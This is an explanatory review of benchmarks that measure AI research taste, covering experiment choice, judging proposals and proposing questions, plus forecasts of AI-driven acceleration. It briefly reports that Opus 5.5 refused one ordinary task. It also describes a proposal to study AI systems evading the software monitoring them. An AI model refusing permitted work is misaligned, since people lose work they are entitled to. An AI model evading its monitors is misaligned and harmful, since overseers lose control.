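Opus 5.5 did best and is the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval lies above the experts. Its result comes from seven of the eight tasks because it refused one. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks to average over. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

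Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, because separating the two roles might have handicapped models that work best with direct access to the code. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it had reached as a Researcher.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), after doubling every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can hold because the first hours of a run usually bring large gains and the later hours small ones. For example, if the expert scores 1 and each doubling of chip time adds 0.1, a model that uses its time twice as well as the expert scores 1.1, and one that uses it four times as well scores 1.2. Opus 5.5 comes close to this pattern, with 2.3 times the expert's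 efficiency and a final score 14% higher.

The same flattening may account for some of the sudden acceleration. Between o1 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose a similar 2.2-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 19-fold. Models may have reached scores at which even a small improvement takes an expert many hours, rather than having begun to learn experiment design faster in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn's method reduces some distortions of this kind by comparing each model with a reference near its own level (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0) and then converting the result into expert units. They also found that the break in the compute trend remained under nearly every change they made to the analysis. Still, the trend in the performance multiplier is the better guide to how much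 further a model will get with a given problem, while the faster compute trend matters to a laboratory that is short of chips.

### Where models and experts differed

The run transcripts contain evidence about decisions that the scores don't show separately, such as how to interpret a small improvement. Training a neural network involves chance, so repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. If the junior colleague's model gets 812 sums right with one mixture of data and 815 with another, he needs to know how much the score varies when he changes nothing. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn judged models worse than the experts at deciding whether a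 result was significant.

The experts also abandoned work more readily. They usually changed one thing per experiment, proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled five of them. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment, proposed about 24 experiments per run and cancelled fewer than one, typically because of a bug. It still did at least roughly as well as the experts, with a compute multiplier of 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70). Apparently, either good scientific habits aren't essential for a high score on these tasks, or models make up for lacking them in other ways. If a benchmark scores only the final submission, the score doesn't show whether a conclusion was sound or was careless but happened to do no harm.

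Some of these habits depend on the scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn tried one that kept Opus 5.0 from idling while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output. The model began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results and listing the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.3. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, so there may have been no gain.

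Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the models had any new ideas. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions into four classes. Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, Composed ones combine published components in a new way, Modified ones change the structure of at least one component, and Invented ones have a component with no precedent in the literature. Composed submissions were the most common class among the more successful runs, and Modified ones were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 submissions were Invented, nor were any of the about 1,600 experiments inside the best runs.

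None of the human submissions were Invented either: 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. A Researcher with 40 chip hours and a score to raise can evidently do very well by combining known methods, so both models and people had little reason to try inventing new ones. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether models can invent.

Another check comes closer to testing the third decision, what counts as an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks to hide the metric. They told the Researcher that a program would score its submissions, but not how, and no longer gave it practice data from the same source as the test. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the metric, so the lower figures probably understate how well the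 models would compare with people under the same conditions.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often found public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a test this way requires deciding what to treat as evidence, and Opus 5.0 was better at it. Even so, the Researcher never had to decide what was worth measuring, because it was guessing at somebody else's criterion, much as an agent on PaperBench guesses at the rubric.

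### Taste or skill at raising a score

A sceptic could say that *TasteVal* measures how well a model optimises a metric, rather than its research taste. Much of the support for this objection comes from Jaffe and Sherburn themselves. They designed the tasks to be easy to score, with quick and reliable feedback. They attribute progress so far mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. The strongest submissions used no novel ideas. If the sceptic is right, a high compute multiplier indicates only that a model searches efficiently for a better score.

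Torres (2026) wrote in *No. 030*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that the results suggest AI is "approaching the capacity to direct autonomous research programs". *TasteVal* gives little support for that, because directing a programme includes choosing its problems and dropping the ones that aren't worth pursuing, and the Researcher can do neither.

The best reply is that searching efficiently for a better score takes judgment when attempts are limited. A Researcher in *TasteVal* gets a few dozen experiments. It has to guess which will be informative, interpret the results and revise its plan, which covers most of the definition of experimental taste. Without that judgment, older models such as o1 typically produced one working solution and then used their remaining experiments to vary its settings. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier about 30 times as high with the same Coder, so coding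 ability cannot explain the difference. The hidden-metric tasks also support this reply, because a model that could only follow a visible score should have lost nearly all of its multiplier when the score was hidden, but both models kept at least 40%.

Other researchers' use of the word "taste" also supports the reply. *TastyBench* considers taste important for automating AI research because "it acts as a compute efficiency multiplier", which is close to how Jaffe and Sherburn measure it. But *TastyBench* means both tactical and strategic taste. A researcher who avoids a fruitless problem saves all the compute it would have used, and a multiplier measured only after the problem has been assigned can't include that saving. The objection therefore holds against the broad claim that *TasteVal* tests research taste in general, but not against the narrower claim that it tests experimental taste.

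*Research is exploration*, a comment on the AI Futures Model, argues that taste "isn't just a generic capacity or quantity you have". It describes taste as rules of thumb for planning experiments, which people learn by doing experiments or by hearing and reading about them, and which only partly carry over to new situations. If that is right, a model may have excellent taste in one-hour experiments on a single chip, which it has read a lot about, and much worse taste in experiments that use thousands of chips for weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn give the small scale of their tasks as a reason the multiplier may be too high for the most advanced AI research.

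A test by Anthropic comes closer to everyday research because the model has no score to raise. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, Anthropic took real research sessions and compared a model's proposed next step with the human researcher's. Opus 4.7's step counted as better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. This suggests that models can show judgment about experiments even without a metric. However, the ground truth is weaker than in *TasteVal*, since a step that looks better may not lead to a better result. The human researcher had also chosen the subject of the session before the comparison began.

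### Predicting results before running experiments

Researchers can save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste would need no new experiments because the existing ones would already imply everything needed for the next design.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how far models are from this by asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 *TasteVal* runs. They gave the models a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. They then divided each model's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if scores had changed by an average of 0.04 between consecutive experiments and the prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error would be 0.5.

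Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that, because scores vary by chance, even someone who knew each experiment's true average would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that limit. Their error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and at that pace they would close 90% of the gap in October 2030.

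This is slow compared with the compute multiplier, which rose about eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. Better forecasts of scores probably explain only part of the recent gains, but even a modest improvement could save many hours if it identifies the experiments least likely to help. Forecasting exact scores may also be harder than necessary, because a Researcher choosing between two experiments only needs to know which will do better.

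*AI Research Preference Models* uses this easier form of the problem, after finding that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results. It adds a judge to AIRA-dojo, an agent that builds up a tree of solutions to a task by repeatedly modifying the best one so far. At each step the agent writes 15 possible modifications. The judge compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. For each comparison, the judge sees the two candidates' plans and code, along with earlier solutions and their scores. The judge is the same small open model that powers the agent, with no extra training for the purpose. (Other researchers have proposed training a model as the judge in such a search, but did not carry the idea out.)

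One version of the judge only reads and reasons. The other first spends five minutes on pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data or for fewer rounds, and those minutes count against the agent's 24 hours. On the AIRS-Bench tasks, the reasoning judge averaged 0.711 and the judge with pilots 0.729, compared with 0.684 for random choice and 0.748 for running all 15 candidates and picking the best immediate result. The judge with pilots thus achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice, and the reasoning judge about 40%. Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours.

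The advantage is small. On a randomly chosen task, a random run with a judge beats a random run without one about 59% of the time, and the intervals for both versions barely exclude 50%. Pilots also took enough time that the version with pilots started slowly and overtook the other only later.

A separate test on past runs shows more clearly what the pilots add. It used 1,000 pairs of solutions from 40 other tasks, and the judge had to pick the one that had led to the better eventual result. GPT-5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time by reasoning alone, and 69% when another model weighed all three arguments. With GPT-5 as the judge, five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it to 84%. (The ground truth is slightly unfair to slow starters. The original search had spent more effort on solutions with good early scores, which gave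 them more chances to do well later.)

These results fit the argument in *Research is exploration* that longer thinking probably brings sharply diminishing returns until a researcher gets more feedback from reality. A few minutes of real evidence helped far more than pooling the opinions of three strong models. The results also complicate the idea that taste is judgment exercised before the results are known, because part of the skill is finding a quick pilot experiment that indicates whether the full one is worth running. Pilots that used all the data were more reliable than pilots on a sample. Pilots that left out the schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, often gave misleading results.

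Every choice in these tests was between ways to raise a score on a given task. A supervisor could use such a judge to decide which of the junior colleague's mixtures to try first, but not whether to spend the month on arithmetic at all.

### From experimental taste to forecasts

The distinction matters a lot for the taste-only acceleration in the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes this acceleration as a process in which AI researchers as good as the best human experts would double their own research taste, then double it again in less time, and so on until something else limited them.

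Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured growth rate into the model. Because the model ties taste to general capability rather than to dates, they compared the compute multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. They had started from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, which imply a doubling about every eight points. Substituting 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only acceleration from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

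Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that it applies to research on far larger machines. It also assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate. They say that *TasteVal* does not measure "picking problems worth solving".

The forecast is sensitive to that last assumption. Suppose a laboratory's overall taste is the geometric mean of two multipliers, one for choosing experiments and one for choosing problems. If the first doubles every 4.6 points and the second doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than the doubling every eight points or so that Kokotajlo had assumed, so the new evidence would push the forecast later instead of earlier. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of taste combine this way, and the choice of problems is probably improving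 somewhat. But both the direction and the size of the revision depend on the ability to choose problems, which none of the eight tasks tests.

Their other exercise uses an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up its own algorithmic progress without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain from AI doing more research work is too small for this. When Jaffe and Sherburn add the gain from better-chosen experiments, the process sustains itself over most of the plausible range for how much progress depends on researcher quality. This result assumes that AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the process sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A laboratory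 without human researchers would also need AI to choose its problems, so this calculation, too, depends on the part of taste that *TasteVal* does not measure.

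## Judging which research proposals deserve effort

The laboratory might have time to spend a month on the model's arithmetic or to study what further training overwrites in a model, but not both. Several benchmarks give a language model this kind of choice. The language model either picks the better of two short proposals or decides whether a single proposal is good enough to carry out. It runs no experiments and writes no code.

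Benchmarks for judging research proposals use experts' preferences among the proposals, reviewers' scores for the finished papers, those papers' citation counts, or the results of the completed research as ground truth.

### Experts' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. It focuses on AI safety, the study of risks from AI and how to reduce them, because a program can't score much of the field's progress.

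To produce the proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pitch and wrote questions that might have motivated it. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human pitches, which raised their quality but made them less novel.

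One of the 135 proposals is about AI systems that try to get around the software monitoring them. It would test whether such a system does better after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions under the monitor. The plan compares three conditions and allows about three weeks for the main engineering. To rate the proposal, a researcher has to guess whether the transcripts would help and whether the result would change what anyone builds.

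Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and stated their confidence. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes per proposal. Then they split into pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores. Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were 5s.

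Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, strongly confident researchers agreed with members of the other pair 68% of the time. Across all confidence levels, agreement after the discussions was 49%, so talking alone was not enough. Recordings of the discussions show why people differed. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading wouldn't remove these last two kinds of disagreement, which are matters of taste.

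Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human accuracy, they compared each researcher's preference with scores from others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. The preferences and scores agreed 77% of the time, or between 70% and 82% under other ways of applying the ten-pair limit. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

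Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences (38 and 27), and four supplied none. A model with a high score has therefore mostly predicted the taste of two people, though the 77% indicates that their colleagues share much of it.

The best of the 19 models was Fable 5, at 60%. With $p$ as the share of correct answers and $n$ as the number of pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

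The 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%, about two standard errors each way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The formula also wrongly assumes that the 92 pairs are independent. A model that overrates one proposal may get several of its pairs wrong at once. If the 92 pairs held only as much information as 46 independent ones, the interval would run from 46% to 74%. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, and if 19 models had all guessed independently at random, the top score would have reached 60% about half the time.

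The human figure is uncertain too. With 85 usable pairs, its interval runs from about 68% to 86% before any allowance for overlap. People probably did better than Fable 5, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

Fable 5's accuracy varied with the type of pair. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of these, which guessing would rarely achieve. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The proposals in those pairs answer the same question, and models tended to prefer whichever answered it more directly, even though both people and models were told not to judge by this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so some of the shortfall comes from failing to follow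 the instructions rather than from a lack of taste. But models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, a sign that their views weren't firm.

A common objection is that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, whereas each model answered alone. People agreed clearly more often than chance only after talking, so the benchmark compares single models with people who have had help. TASTE's designers have replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion, and Fable 5 did improve from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. This reply is only partly convincing, because no other model improved with more thinking in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried, and they did not test models in discussion. TASTE's designers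 also granted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, which is the narrower conclusion the data support.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the benchmark in November with three of them. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only a score below 40% would suggest that a model did worse than guessing.

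The rerun's results contrast sharply with those of *TasteVal*, where GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, chose experiments about as well as the best experts or better. Perhaps judging proposals is a separate skill that has barely improved. Or the preferences of a few researchers, who spent ten minutes on each proposal, may be too noisy or too personal to reveal an improvement. Ninety-two pairs are too few to determine which explanation is right.

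### Reviewers' scores

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more narrowly whether the planned experiments could answer the question. If the junior colleague planned to train his model on the same 1,000 sums he would test it on, his proposal would be unsound, however much the laboratory needed to restore the model's arithmetic ability.

They started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from other qualities. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed with one another, and dropped those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each remaining paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. An automatic check compared the extracted claims with the original text. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 labelled sound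 and 458 unsound.

Twelve models classified each proposal. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then instructed the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. This cut approvals to 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% of the sound ones.

If a laboratory had 50 sound and 50 unsound proposals, models given the ordinary prompt would approve 83 of them, of which 37 would be unsound. With the strict prompt, they would approve 28, of which 10, more than a third, would be unsound, and they would reject 32 sound proposals. Averaged over the two groups, the models were right 58.9% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. The choice of prompt mostly changed how readily models approved proposals, and hardly changed how well they distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones.

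Models reacted very differently to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary prompt, rejecting 64.6% of the unsound proposals and accepting 74.6% of the sound ones, but it rejected every proposal under the strict prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 judged better under the strict prompt, rejecting 72.2% of the unsound proposals, up from 28.2%, while still accepting 66.4% of the sound ones.

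The labels may reflect hindsight, because conference reviewers read the whole paper and a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of a plan that looked reasonable beforehand. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models' false approval rate was 64.8% by these researchers' labels and 65.3% by the reviewers' labels on the same proposals, so hindsight doesn't explain the models' leniency. The published rates also imply that the researchers and reviewers agreed on about 80% of these proposals, and that the researchers judged more harshly. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these figures are a rough indication of how well people do, not a human baseline.

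Recalling the papers doesn't seem to have affected the results much either. Models trained before the 2026 submissions approved unsound proposals from that year at a similar rate, 77.5%. The models did detect blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, though it missed subtler flaws. Several newer generations of models have come out since, so the exact rates are out of date, but an agent that approves three-quarters of unsound plans would waste a lot of computing on its own bad ideas.

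Soundness concerns what counts as an answer and which experiment to run next. A sound plan can address a question that isn't worth a month of work, and a high score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a model could recognize such a question.

### Citations

Citations come closer to measuring whether a project was worth doing, because they show that other researchers used it. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It fits a straight line to the count,

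$$C(t) = a + bt$$

where $C(t)$ is the number of citations after $t$ months and $b$ is the velocity. A paper that goes from 30 citations in its fifth month to 90 in its fifteenth gains about six a month.

The benchmark began with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models (training by trial and reward), all with at least 20 citations. Its creators narrowed these to 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model condensed each abstract into a paragraph that described the method and left out the results. The model being tested then compared these paragraphs in pairs and recommended which project to pursue. A chess-style rating system turned its choices into a ranking, and the model's score was the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by velocity.

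Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally poor at this. They did no better when told that only citations mattered, or when simply asked which paper had gained citations faster. So even if they had been picking the better science and citations reward something else, they also failed at predicting citations, although the papers were old enough that they could have been in the models' training data. Longer summaries of 25 of the papers didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given the full introductions and method sections, which often discuss the results.

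*TastyBench* concludes that these models, now about a year old, did not have superhuman taste, but it does not call them worse than people, because nobody had tested people. The proxy is another reason for caution, because citations also favor famous authors and laboratories with enough computing power to run impressive experiments. A method that others can add to their own code in an afternoon will also collect citations faster than an explanation of why something fails. If the researcher in the arithmetic example found a mixture of data that restored the sums, everyone who trains models might cite her. She might get far fewer citations for proving that no mixture could, even if the proof saved other laboratories months of work.

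The choice of papers narrows the test further, because all 38 had been published and had found an audience. A model therefore never had to recognize an idea that would fail, which is perhaps the most useful skill in judging proposals.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Two studies of the same kind of research idea, one before anyone had tried it and one after, show how much reviewers can miss when they see only a proposal. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed a mixture of those ideas and a language model's, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', though somewhat less feasible.

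In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Compared with the scores given to the ideas before they were carried out, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty. The model's ideas lost their initial lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

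Because the researchers did not choose which ideas they worked on, the difference can't come from people working harder on their own ideas. However, the sample is small, and the final scores were still reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers were judging finished experiments rather than plans. The model also dates from 2024, and current models may well produce ideas that hold up better. The finding about the reviewers is less likely to go out of date, because qualified people read the plans carefully and still favoured ideas whose scores fell once the experiments were done.

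This affects every test that scores judgment before execution. Suppose that in 70% of pairs, experts prefer the proposal that will turn out better. A judge who knew every outcome in advance would agree with the experts only 70% of the time. On a benchmark like TASTE, that judge would appear to have worse taste than the human researchers, who agree with each other 77% of the time. A judge who copied the experts perfectly would score 100% and still choose the worse project in 30% of pairs. Nobody knows how often TASTE's experts prefer the better proposal, because the benchmark has no results from carrying out its proposals.

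A TASTE score, good or poor, is therefore weaker evidence about a model's judgment than it first appears. Training models on such preferences is risky for the same reason. A model could learn to write proposals that experts like to read, and Si and colleagues found that a model could already do this without producing better projects.

| Ground truth | When it becomes available | What can affect it besides the quality of the choice |
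|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferences, as in TASTE | After about ten minutes per proposal | Expectations and habits that the experts share |
| Reviewers' scores, as in SoundnessBench | Once the paper is finished | How the results turned out and how well the paper presents them |
| Citations, as in TastyBench | More than a year after publication | Fame, computing power and ease of reuse |
| Results after execution, as in Si and colleagues | After 100 hours or more per idea | The skill of whoever carried out the idea |

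Results after execution are the best of these, but they take a lot of work to obtain. The 43 projects took at least 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. At the same rate, carrying out the 50 proposals in TASTE would take at least 5,000 hours. Laboratories have records of finished projects, but those records omit the proposals they turned down, so they can't show when a judge wrongly rejected a good idea. Si and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning ideas at random.

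Automated experiments make outcomes easier to measure in some cases. *AI Research Preference Models*, for instance, checked its judges' choices against measured results. But the two solutions in each comparison were attempts at the same task with the same metric. When two proposals address different questions, carrying out both may not reveal which was the better choice. If one project restores a model's arithmetic and the other explains why models forget, both have succeeded. Experts still have to judge which success was worth more, though they can at least see what each project found.

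### Choosing from a list

Even with perfect ground truth, it is debatable whether picking from a supplied list counts as setting the direction of research.

Judging proposals arguably counts as choosing what to investigate, because much direction-setting works this way. Funding panels and heads of laboratories mostly choose among proposals that other people have written, and their choices determine which areas get money and staff. Most pairs in TASTE involve a similar choice, because the two proposals address different problems. A judge who prefers a study of monitoring to a study of deceptive models is deciding what to investigate, and the score depends on that decision. Baig and colleagues also point out that a model that predicted expert judgments well could stand in for researchers' feedback, which would make it useful to a laboratory even if it produced no research ideas.

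Judging proposals arguably leaves out the harder part of choosing what to investigate, because each proposal already contains a question, a planned result and a method. The judge doesn't have to notice a problem or find a way to approach it. In the arithmetic example, someone had to spot the bad sums before they could appear in a proposal. The judge also can't add an option. If both proposals in a pair are poor, as the low scores suggest many were, it has to pick one, whereas a good researcher would ask for better ideas. SoundnessBench does let a model reject every proposal, but only for flaws in the method.

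Choosing from a list of proposals tests part of deciding which area gets resources, provided that the options differ in what they investigate. It doesn't test deciding which question to ask, because the list already contains the questions. A model may well be better at one of these decisions than the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

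## Proposing the questions to investigate

A judge who picks from a list doesn't have to come up with a question, and scientists who use AI still mostly come up with their questions themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring a field, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied it and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

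In three benchmarks from October and November 2026, the model proposes the question to investigate. To judge whether the question is good, one benchmark relies on other models, another on graders who compare it with a leading scholar's question, and the third on papers that researchers later published.

### Small experiments inspired by a new paper

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, so recent that hardly anyone could have followed them up. Kanke told the models to use each paper as inspiration and choose their own questions and methods, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn had fixed the problem in advance in *TasteVal*. Each model read the paper and its code, searched the literature, and proposed five small experiments that would indicate whether a direction deserved a larger study. It did this once as a single agent and once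 as a team of four copies, where two drafted proposals, a third criticised them and a fourth settled on the final five.

Every proposal had to state a hypothesis and a "registered event", a number passing a threshold set in advance. One hypothesis was that a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and its event was a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The agent then estimated the probability of each event and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

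Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one chip for each. Three models audited the 412 experiments that produced a result. Kanke calls an experiment sound if most auditors found that it followed its plan and gave valid evidence, and valuable if their median rating of its research value was 2 or 3 on a 0-to-3 scale. An experiment counts as new if neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the three auditors, found close prior work.

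By these standards, 194 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Kanke also assessed which of them a competent reader of the paper would have thought of anyway. Three models acting as reviewers estimated how many of ten researchers would list each experiment among their first ten follow-ups. Separately, all six tested models wrote such lists from the paper alone.

| Model | Experiments proposed | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and not obvious | On a list of obvious follow-ups |
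|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 33 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra do equally well in the third column, but Astra proposed four times as many experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. A benchmark that counted only sound and new results would not measure this difference. Across all models, 73 of the 194 successful experiments went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would have listed.

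The reviewers classified 66% of the completed experiments as building on the paper and 24% as checking one of its claims. Only 5%, or 19 experiments, opened a direction that the paper merely prompted, and Astra and Sol proposed 17 of those. The figure is low partly because the agents had to explain on a form how each experiment followed from the paper, so an agent with a good idea about something else had no reason to submit it. Kanke had also chosen the papers, so the agents never made the first of the six research decisions, which area gets resources.

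*rTaste* does let the agent make the third decision, what counts as an answer. Astra and Sol usually required the cautious end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other four models mostly required only the measured value to. The registered events occurred in 25% of Astra's and Sol's sound experiments and in 52% of Fable's and Opus's. Four agents tested the hypothesis about prediction errors, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had set the threshold at 5 points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Counting passes would therefore reward agents for setting easy tests, and Kanke sensibly did not use them as a measure of success.

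The agents were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment they had written first did about as well. The first choice beat it by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. The first choice was sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

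The agents' forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while forecasts based only on how often such events usually occur would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five plans, was about as accurate as the agent that had read the code and searched the literature. The agents knew that every experiment would run, whatever their rankings. An agent spending a limited budget might think harder, and Kanke proposes testing that next.

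### Models as judges of value

All the labels in *rTaste* come from models, and the most important one, research value, depends on an experiment's result as well as its question. The auditors' instructions define a research value of 2 as "a meaningful, credible, supported finding", and the auditors saw how the experiment had turned out, though not the original paper. A careful test of a minor question could therefore score 2, while a test of an important question that produced only noisy results would score 1. The 194 successes are mostly small studies that produced good evidence on questions nobody had answered, which is a real achievement but doesn't show that all 194 questions were worth asking.

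Auditors are most reliable when they look for faults in execution. In a check on ten experiments, Kanke had another model insert a known defect into a copy of each, and the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. Novelty was harder to judge, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding close prior work for 28 of the 415 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol finding it for 117. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) also found that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts.

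The auditors agreed more on research value, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.69, but models may agree because they share habits. Kanke found that an agent's ranking was closer to those of judges from the same company than to those of other judges. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested. On TASTE, the test of safety proposals run at Anthropic, the best model matched researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, so agreement among models is weak evidence that researchers would agree with them.

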